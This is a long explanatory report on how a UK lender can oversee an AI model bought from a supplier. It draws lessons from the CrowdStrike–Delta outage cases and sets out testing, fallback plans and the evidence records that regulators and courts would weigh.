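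Passengers have done better against Delta. The airline said it could not resume flights because it relied on CrowdStrike and Microsoft, according to The Hill's *Judge rules Delta must face lawsuit over massive computer outage*. In May 2025 a federal judge in Atlanta nevertheless let five of the nine named passengers claim that Delta had broken its contract by failing to give refunds. Five could also claim under the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international flights, as Claims Journal's *Delta Must Face Passenger Lawsuit Over Massive CrowdStrike Outage* (2025) reports. The judge dismissed the other claims.

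The treaty has its own reasonable-steps test. An airline escapes liability for delay if it proves that it and its agents took all measures that could reasonably be required to avoid the damage, or that no such measures were possible. The burden of proof is on the airline, whereas in a case against a UK senior manager the regulator has to prove that the manager failed to take reasonable steps. Delta would therefore need records of its backups, its decisions that weekend and its reasons for them.

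| Who lost money | Who they turned to | Latest known result |
|---|---|---|
| Delta | CrowdStrike | Gross negligence, trespass and a narrower fraud claim continue; discovery under way in spring 2026 |
| Passengers | CrowdStrike | Dismissed in 2025; appeal failed in May 2026; passengers asked for a rehearing in June |
| Passengers | Delta | Refund and treaty claims continue; judge revived some dismissed claims in January 2026 |
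| United Airlines | Its insurers | Seven paid; one refused its $5 million share |

The Fifth Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court, upheld the Texas dismissal without giving reasons. The passengers then asked all of its judges to reconsider (Chiem, 2026, *Flyers Ask Full 5th Circ. To Rehear CrowdStrike IT Outage Suit*). Caulder (2026) reported the ruling on their revived claims against Delta in *Delta Customers Get Green Light For Tweaked IT Outage Suit*. The Deregulation Act is specific to American aviation, so the Texas dismissal is little guide to whether a lender's customers could sue a model's developer.

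The US Department of Transportation also told carriers that it considered the cancellations within their control, so they had to provide the meals and hotels they had promised. Within days it opened an inquiry into Delta's handling of the fault, which had begun at another company. It closed the inquiry almost two years later, in June 2026, as iTnews' *US closes probe into 2024 Delta Air Lines meltdown* reported.

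Insurance covered some of the losses. All of United's insurers except Homesite paid for its outage losses, and United is suing Homesite, according to Insurance Business' *United Airlines says Homesite alone refused to pay its CrowdStrike claim* (2026). Homesite argues that others have already compensated United in full (Law360's *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says*). CrowdStrike has offered settlements to some customers, but it describes the total as immaterial and expects its own insurers to cover all of it. A lender should check whether its cyber policy covers losses from a supplier's system that still runs but gives worse answers, because a policy written for outages may not.

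### What CrowdStrike changed

CrowdStrike's August 2024 report describes its fixes. The sensor now checks that an item exists before reading it, and the company tests every new pattern before release. It also releases each new file in stages, first to a small group of machines (canary testing) and then to successively larger groups. At each stage, CrowdStrike waits to see how the machines behave and reverses the release if it finds a problem. If the July file had gone to 1% of the affected machines first, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million.

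Customers can also now choose where and when to install content updates, and can subscribe to release notes that describe them. A hospital could install an update on its office computers first and in its emergency department a day later, but the emergency department would then go a day longer without protection against a new attack.

AI suppliers could offer something similar for filters and hidden instructions. For example, the lender could choose to receive filter changes a week after other customers, with a note of what had changed, and run its 550 test messages during that week. The supplier could still apply urgent safety fixes to everyone at once. A small lender can't force a supplier to build this option, but a large bank or a cloud company might be able to. CrowdStrike's changes show that such an option is technically possible for a product that has to respond quickly to threats.

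### What a lender can copy

The lender can run its own trial group when it chooses to move to a new model version. If it sends 5% of its messages to the new version, a failure that doubles the miss rate will cause the model to miss two extra vulnerable customers a month instead of 40. But the trial will hardly ever reveal that failure, because the group includes only about 50 vulnerable customers a month and the expected number of misses would rise only from two to four. A trial group works well for finding crashes, missing labels and slow replies, but is poorly suited to finding worse judgement.

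A better trial is to let the old version keep sorting the messages while the new one labels copies. Staff then read only the messages on which the two disagree. Labeling the copies would add about $45 a month at the prices used earlier, and if the versions disagreed on 300 messages, reading them would take about five hours. No customer depends on the new version until the lender approves it. The trial works only while the supplier still offers the old version, and it can't test a filter change that reaches both versions on the same day.

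A second supplier helps only if it does not share the first one's fault. CrowdStrike's *Technical Details* explains that computers running Linux or macOS escaped the July crash because they do not use the faulty file. A lender that rents a model directly and keeps a complaints package in reserve may find that the package uses the same model. The lender also needs a baseline for the second model, because instructions that suit one model may not suit another. Running the 550 test messages through the second model once a month would cost about $30 a year.

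The firm could fall back on manual sorting. Suppose again that tired staff miss 10% of vulnerable customers, while the supplier's update has raised its model's miss rate to 8% and the second supplier's model misses 6%.

| What the lender does during the fault | Vulnerable customers missed each month | Staff time each month |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the faulty model running | 80 | None |
| Has staff sort everything | 100 | 167 hours |
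| Switches to the second model | 60 | None |
| Keeps the faulty model's flags and has staff read everything else | 8 or more | 145 hours |

The last option works best because a customer is missed only if both the model and a person overlook them. The figure of 8 is too optimistic because it depends on their mistakes being unrelated, and a message that is hard for a model is often hard for a tired person. But even if staff caught only half of what the model missed, the total would be back at the original 40. The lender can't know which option is best until it has tested its staff on the same messages as the model, which few firms have probably done.

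A fallback also needs people who are free that day. The lender receives about 480 messages each working day, which take eight hours to read, so one trained employee could handle them. If it takes a week to find and train that person, about 230 messages from vulnerable customers will be waiting. The lender could test its plan each year by sorting one day's messages by hand, which would also show whether anyone still has access to the old system.

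### A crash and a worse answer

Anyone using one of the crashed computers knew immediately that something was wrong. CrowdStrike withdrew its update after 78 minutes, whereas Anthropic took a month to start fixing the routing fault of August 2025. The lender receives about 18 messages in 78 minutes, so a doubled miss rate would be unlikely to harm even one extra customer in that time, but over a month it would harm 40 extra customers.

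Staged release lets CrowdStrike stop a faulty file after the first group of machines because a crash shows up in its data within minutes. But an AI supplier could move a new model through every stage without learning that it misses more of the lender's vulnerable customers than the old one did. The lender should welcome staged release as protection against outages, but it still needs its own tests to detect worse answers.

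The lender would recover more easily than Delta in one respect. An AI supplier can reverse a change on its own servers for every customer at once, without anyone having to visit thousands of machines. But messages the model has already put in the wrong queue stay there until the lender finds them.

Visibility also affects what the parties would argue about in court. Delta and CrowdStrike agree on when the outage began, so they can argue about what Delta did in each of the next 65 hours. A lender and its customers would first have to argue about when a reasonable firm would have noticed the fault.

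## What a defensible oversight record contains

If a lender and its customers disagree about when a reasonable firm would have noticed a fault, the best evidence will usually be documents that the lender's staff wrote at the time. The FCA would want the same documents if it investigated the manager, and not having them may itself get the firm into trouble. According to Regulation Tomorrow, a firm could breach the FCA's principles on skill, care and diligence and on management and control if it can't demonstrate adequate governance, for instance because it doesn't monitor its AI's output.

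No UK rule lists what the record must contain. The law firm Ropes & Gray advises firms to prepare a "supervisory evidence pack", which includes an inventory of AI systems, approvals, minutes, risk and supplier assessments, model tests and logs of repairs. A firm whose supplier can change the model without notice should also keep its change notices, the contract terms it asked for and did not get, and its reasons for deciding against precautions. For the lender's message sorter, the full list might look like this:

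| Item | What it helps to prove | To whom | Who keeps it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register of models, versions, tools and data sources | What the lender was running on a given day | Regulator, supplier | Technology team |
| Named manager and delegations | Who had to act, and who could | Regulator | Compliance |
| Risk rating and reasons | Why the sorter got as much attention as it did | Regulator | Risk team |
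| Supplier checks, with terms requested and refused | What the lender knew about notice when it signed | Regulator, court | Purchasing team |
| Baseline and thresholds | What counted as a failure before anyone saw a result | Court, regulator | Test analyst, with a copy in compliance |
| Test and monitoring results | When the lender could have noticed a change | Court, regulator, supplier | Test analyst |
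| Change notices and decisions | That someone read the supplier's warnings and responded | Regulator, court | Technology team |
| Incidents, redress and reports | How the lender treated the people affected | Customers, ombudsman, regulator | Complaints team |
| Board papers and challenges | That directors asked questions and got answers | Regulator | Company secretary |
| Fallback plan and rehearsal | That the lender could stop using the model | Regulator | Customer service |
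| Reasons for steps not taken | That the lender considered a precaution and why it declined | Court, regulator | Senior manager |

### The system and the people in charge

The register needs a separate line, with start and end dates, for every part of the service that can change on its own, such as the model name the lender requests, the model's instructions, the filters and the documents the model looks up. If the supplier keeps something secret, the lender should write "supplier does not disclose", because a blank could also mean that nobody asked. WilmerHale's *AI and the UK Financial Conduct Authority* (2026) warns of enforcement risk where decision-makers don't understand the limitations of their data. The lender should therefore record limitations such as having very few messages about gambling in its test set.

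A senior manager's formal statement of responsibilities may cover customer service in general without mentioning the sorter. The lender can add a page that names the manager responsible for the sorter, the analyst who runs the weekly test, and everyone who may stop the model. The FCA's *Specific guidance on senior manager conduct rules* advises firms to make reporting lines clear, especially where someone has two bosses, and to tell staff what they have authority to do. If only the manager can stop the sorter, and the test fails on the first day of the manager's two-week holiday, the model could miss about 19 extra people before the manager returns.

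The risk rating can be a single word if the reasons follow it. The firm might rate the sorter "high" because its mistakes hurt people already in difficulty and nobody checks its labels, but not "very high", because staff can take over within a day. Someone should review the rating whenever another department finds a new use for the labels.

### The supplier's answers and notices

Suppose the lender asked for 30 days' notice of any change to the model, its filters or its hidden instructions, and the supplier refused. The lender should keep both emails. They are evidence that it tried to get notice, but also that it knew from then on that it might get none. The next entry should therefore record what the lender did instead, such as starting weekly tests. The refusal is unlikely to surprise the FCA. MLex reported that the FCA heard from around 140 firms during 2025 and concluded that they find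 it challenging to assess suppliers' AI.

For each change notice, the lender needs to record the date the supplier published it, the date someone read it, and a decision. Most decisions will be "not our model, no action", which takes a few seconds to write. If the dates show that staff regularly read notices nine days late, the lender can fix the problem before a notice with a 14-day deadline arrives.

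### Baselines and test results

To prove that the lender set its thresholds before seeing the results, the analyst can send compliance a copy of the thresholds and test messages on the day the lender approves them. An easier method is to send a hash, a short code calculated from a file that no longer matches if anyone edits the file. Either record should be stored where the analyst can't alter it.

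The lender should keep every test result, including passes, and the model's full answers, because once the supplier has withdrawn a model, nobody can rerun it to check how it treated bereavement messages in March. At the message lengths used earlier, a year of weekly tests on 550 messages takes up less than 100 megabytes. If the analyst misses a week, the log should include the reason (for example, "analyst ill, test run on Thursday"), because an unexplained gap will attract more suspicion.

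### Customers, directors and the fallback

The FCA's complaints rules apply to decisions made with AI, as Bird & Bird's *The FCA publishes its expectations of UK financial services firms* points out. The lender must therefore log complaints about the sorter like any others. Many people whose message went into the wrong queue will never know that a model was involved, so the incident file should list everyone the lender found was affected, what happened to each of them and what the lender did to put things right. It should also record decisions not to report an incident to the regulator, and the reasons for them.

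The accountants Manchanda and Reid, in *Mills Review*, advise boards to insist that the papers for each meeting describe the possible failures, their signs and the planned response. The minutes are better evidence if they include the questions asked. "The board noted the report" could be written even if nobody had read it. A more useful minute would record that a director asked how many vulnerable customers the sorter misses, and that the manager estimated 40 a month but said the true figure could be anywhere from 27 to 60.

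Manchanda and Reid also want boards to check that the firm has a plan in case a supplier "changes, degrades or fails". Freshfields describe a draft report on financial institutions that includes "kill switch" mechanisms for immediate intervention. For the lender, the best evidence that staff could take over is a dated entry from a rehearsal. The entry might record that on 10 March two employees sorted 480 messages in nine staff hours, an hour more than planned because one of them had lost access to the old queue.

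### Precautions the lender decided against

No firm can take every precaution, so the lender should record which ones it considered but rejected, and why. It might decide against daily testing, for example. With weekly testing, a change is in use for three or four days on average before the next test, and one that doubles the miss rate affects about five extra people in that time. Daily testing would reduce this to one or fewer. But at the 5% significance level it would also produce about 18 false alarms a year instead of two or three, and the lender might conclude that staff would stop taking alarms seriously.

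Another firm could reasonably decide the other way. A court or regulator will care whether the lender used sensible figures and set a date to review them. If two harmful updates arrive in the first six months, the case for daily testing is much stronger, and the lender can no longer defend its choice with its original reason.

### How long to keep the record, and how much weight it carries

The lender must keep records of most lending complaints for at least three years. That is too short for the main record, because a customer generally has six years to sue for breach of contract, and the regulators have six years after learning of a manager's misconduct to begin disciplinary action. It would be sensible to keep the main record for at least seven years after the lender stops using the model, and longer if a dispute is still open. The manager may leave during that time, and before doing so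 should get a written right to see the record afterwards.

However, data protection law says a firm may keep personal data only for as long as it needs them, and the messages often contain details of illness. The lender can use invented messages in the test log and customer reference numbers in the incident file, so it doesn't have to keep thousands of letters for seven years to prove that it ran a test.

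English courts give considerable weight to contemporaneous documents. Under the Civil Evidence Act 1995, a judge weighing a written statement by someone who isn't in court may consider whether they made it at the time of the events and whether they had a motive to misrepresent them. In *Gestmin v Credit Suisse* (2013), Mr Justice Leggatt thought that judges in commercial cases should place little, if any, reliance on witnesses' recollections of meetings and conversations, and should base their findings on documents and known facts. A manager who only remembers asking about filters five years ago is therefore in a much weaker position than one who has the email. TLT's *FCA publishes landmark Mills Review into AI and retail financial services* similarly advises firms to build in accountability and auditability from the start.

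Staff should never backdate an entry, because one altered date could make a court doubt the rest of the file. If they learn on Thursday about something that happened the previous week, they should record it under Thursday's date.

### A silent update in April 2027

Suppose the lender requests its model by a stable name. On 7 April 2027 the supplier starts sending those requests to a newer model without notice, and misses among vulnerable customers rise from 4% to 8%. The lender has already decided to investigate if its weekly test shows a miss rate of 6% and to bring in staff at 8%.

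| Date and time | What happens | Entry in the record |
|---|---|---|
| Mon 5 April, 09:00 | The weekly test passes | "Run 14: missed 23 of 550 (4.2%). No action. R. Patel, analyst." |
| Wed 7 April, 10:00 | The supplier switches the model | None, because the lender doesn't know |
| Mon 12 April, 09:30 | The regression test fails | "Run 15: missed 44 of 550 (8.0%); baseline 22. Repeat run: 45. Supplier still returns the same model name. R. Patel." |
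| 10:15 | Escalation | "Phoned J. Morris, senior manager. Result has reached the limit for bringing in staff. Copied in compliance." |
| 14:00 | Manual review begins | "Staff now read everything the model does not flag. Considered waiting for the supplier: rejected, more people would be missed. J. Morris." |
| 15:00 | Query to the supplier | "Asked whether the model, routing, filters or default settings changed after 09:00 on 5 April, and exactly when. Sent the test messages whose labels changed." |
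| 13–14 April | Search for affected customers | "Read 2,100 unflagged messages. Found 15 vulnerable customers and phoned them all. Three had received payment reminders. Refunded one £12 fee. One complaint, received 8 April: reply due by 3 June." |
| Thu 15 April | The supplier replies | "Supplier says requests have gone to a newer model since 10:00 on 7 April. Old model unavailable. Added this date to the register today." |
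| Fri 16 April | Decision on reporting | "Decided not to report to the FCA: 15 people, delays of about a week at most, no lasting harm found. Will reconsider if more cases appear. J. Morris, with compliance." |
| Thu 22 April, 09:00 | The sorter resumes | "Tested new instructions on 300 unused messages: missed 13 (4.3%). Wrong flags up from 5% to 6%: accepted. Two tests a week until 20 May. J. Morris; S. Lee of compliance questioned the sample size." |

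The faulty model sorted messages unchecked for a little over five days and missed about seven more people than the old model would have. Staff found 15 missed people because the old model also missed some, and because they searched back to the last good test. Nobody could tell which of the 15 the old model would have caught, so the lender was right to phone them all.

If the lender had waited for the supplier's reply, it could have started its search from 7 April and read about 1,500 messages instead of 2,100. That would have saved ten hours of staff time, but people would have waited three more days for a call. One of them had sent a complaint. Staff found it within a week, so the lender still had seven weeks to answer, and the update did not lead to a breach of the eight-week rule.

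S. Lee asked a good question about the sample. The lender had used its 550 regular messages to improve the instructions, so it could fairly test them only on the 300 messages it had not used for that purpose. With 13 misses in those 300, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2.5% to 7.3%. This result reasonably supports restarting with extra tests, but it is weak evidence that the problem is solved. The lender should also keep the original baseline next to the new one.

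### A lender with only an annual questionnaire

Suppose a second lender of the same size uses the same model for the same purpose, but its entire record is a questionnaire the supplier completed in October 2026. The lender asked whether the supplier tests new models before release and whether it informs customers of material changes. The supplier's answers, which may both have been true, were "yes" and "yes, as described in our documentation".

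If the lender doesn't suspect a problem until it sends the next questionnaire in October 2027, the new model will have missed 480 vulnerable customers by then, 240 more than the old one would have. To look for them, staff would have to read about 52,000 unflagged messages, which would take one person more than five months. The lender needs a baseline to show that its miss rate was ever 4%, and dated tests to argue that the change was hard to detect.

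The questionnaire might still support a claim against the supplier if one of the answers was false. But it is evidence about the supplier's general practice on one day, much like the letter Abarca relied on at TSB, and it has almost nothing to do with the lender's own customers.

### Smaller firms and riskier uses

Whether a step is reasonable depends on the size and type of the firm, the manager's responsibilities and the problem, according to Walker Morris' *The Duty of Responsibility and demonstrating reasonable steps*. For example, a firm of five financial advisers might buy an application to summarise its 50 client meetings a month. The firm can't choose the model or see its instructions, and nobody there has time for statistics.

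The firm's record could fit on two pages, plus a folder of emails. The owner writes down what the application does, who made it and who is responsible for it, then emails the maker to ask how customers will hear about changes. Foot Anstey advise firms to work closely with their suppliers and to make sure vulnerable customers don't lose out, so the owner should also ask whether the maker has tested how the application summarises meetings in which a client mentions an illness or a death.

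Once a month, someone runs ten invented meetings through the application and checks the summaries against a list of facts. Ten meetings are too few to detect a rise in errors from 4% to 8%, but enough to show that the application has stopped mentioning illness altogether. The main safeguard is that each adviser reads and corrects every summary before filing it. If corrections usually run at about five a month and suddenly reach 15, the firm has a warning without extra testing. If the application fails, the advisers take notes by hand.

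| | Five advisers, meeting summaries | The lender, message sorter | A large bank, loan decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register | One paragraph | One page, with dates | Central inventory of all systems |
| Responsible person | The owner | One senior manager | Senior manager, plus a separate team that checks the model |
| Regular test | 10 invented meetings a month | 550 messages a week | Thousands of applications, with results for each group of applicants |
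| Fallback | Notes by hand | Staff read unflagged messages | Trained underwriters and a second tested model |
| Time to maintain | About an hour a month | About 20 hours a month | Several full-time employees |

These figures are only illustrations, and risk should matter more than the size of the firm. If the five advisers let the application recommend pensions without reading what it recommends, they would need far better evidence than a large bank needs for a tool that tidies up internal memos.

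### Supervisors' requests and published standards

A supervisor is likely to start with specific questions, such as what the last three tests found and what the firm did about them. HSF Kramer read the Mills Review as meaning that firms should be able to show how senior managers demonstrate reasonable steps, and have a robust way of escalating problems. The FCA describes itself as becoming an "agentic regulator", according to LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026). If it begins to analyse firms' data with AI, a lender that keeps its test results in a spreadsheet will answer requests much more easily than one that keeps them as scanned forms.

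ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from December 2023, covers how an organisation manages AI. A firm that adopts it must assess risks and effects on people, audit itself, have management review the results, and correct what goes wrong. The standard also includes 38 controls, some about suppliers. The firm has to write a "statement of applicability" that gives its reasons for including or leaving out each control. This is similar to the lender's list of steps not taken.

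Outside auditors can certify a firm against ISO/IEC 42001, but the certificate covers how the firm manages AI, not how well any model performs. Anthropic announced its certification in January 2025, and the three faults in its systems began that August. When choosing between two suppliers, the lender could reasonably count a certificate in a supplier's favour, but it would still need to run its own tests.

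The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the first version of its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework is voluntary and doesn't lead to a certificate. It groups the work under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. Its suggestions include keeping an inventory of AI systems, monitoring them in use, planning for failures in other companies' high-risk systems, and having a way to switch off a system that performs badly. It also advises organisations to document the risks they cannot or will not measure. The lender could record, for example, that its test can't detect a fault affecting less than 1% of requests.

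Neither ISO/IEC 42001 nor the NIST framework sets a miss rate or a testing schedule, so two firms could follow the same one and still have very different records. Both documents work best as checklists for finding gaps. A small lender that has covered the items in the first table would gain little from paying for certification, unless its customers or investors insist on it.

### What the rules require, and what goes beyond them

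Many of the suggestions here are inferences from the TSB case, the reasonable steps test and suppliers' past failures. The table separates them from the lender's existing duties.

| Subject | What UK rules require | What is inferred here |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | A statement of responsibilities for each senior manager | A list of people who can stop this model |
| General records | Orderly records that let the regulators check compliance | Model versions, settings and change notices |
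| Supplier's performance | A way to assess it, for critical or important outsourcing | A weekly test of 550 messages |
| Customers' outcomes | Regular monitoring, and a report to the board at least once a year | Limits of 6% and 8% |
| Harm to customers | Appropriate action if the firm caused foreseeable harm | A search back to the last good test |
| Reports to regulators | Openness with them and, from 18 March 2027, reports of the most serious incidents | A note of each decision not to report |
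| Steps not taken | No specific record | A written reason and a review date |

The FCA could accept less than this or expect more. In Investment Week, David Rundle wrote that the examples the FCA published in October do little to clarify what it expects. But a lender that tests monthly for good reasons has not broken a rule merely because another firm tests weekly.

The record can protect the firm as well as the manager. The FCA says in its enforcement guidance that it may be wrong to discipline a firm for an individual's actions if the firm can show it took all reasonable steps to prevent the breach. If an analyst at the lender invented test results for three months, the lender would want to show that compliance had regularly rerun a few of the tests.

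### Objections to keeping such a record

Oversight records often turn into mere paperwork, as TSB's 972-page memorandum did. To prevent this, the lender could review its latest 20 entries each quarter and count how many led someone to act or to decide against acting. If a report has not influenced a decision for a year, staff should probably stop writing it. Much of the useful material takes little effort to record because the testing software can save its own results. The ten steps in the April example needed about 200 words of notes.

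The record can also prove that the firm knew of a risk, which may worry lawyers. If the lender had logged 44 misses on 12 April and done nothing until July, the log would show when its staff knew, and the manager might be accused of being knowingly concerned in a breach. A customer who sued could normally obtain the log, because routine test results are not confidential legal advice.

But staying ignorant would not protect the lender, because regulators and courts also consider what it should have known. Emails and complaints would survive even without a test log, and it is a crime to destroy documents that one knows are relevant to a regulator's investigation. The lender is better protected if it follows every alarm with a decision, even if the decision is to wait two days for a second test. Staff should also separate facts, such as "missed 44 of 550", from guesses, such as "the supplier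 has ruined the model", which the lender may have to explain in court.

The hardest objection to answer is that investigators will read the records with hindsight. An investigator who knows which update caused the damage will go straight to the one warning that mattered. In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995), Kamin and Rachlinski asked some people whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding, and about three-quarters thought the risk was too small to justify it. They told others that the city had skipped the precaution and a flood had followed, and most of that group judged the city negligent.

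When the FCA consulted on its guidance, firms welcomed the promise not to apply later standards, but a promise can't remove a bias people don't notice in themselves. A full record helps because it includes the alarms that came to nothing. If the record showed that the lender had investigated three alarms in the previous year and found no fault, an investigator could see why the manager waited two days for a second test on the fourth. If it contained only the fourth alarm, the delay would look like neglect.
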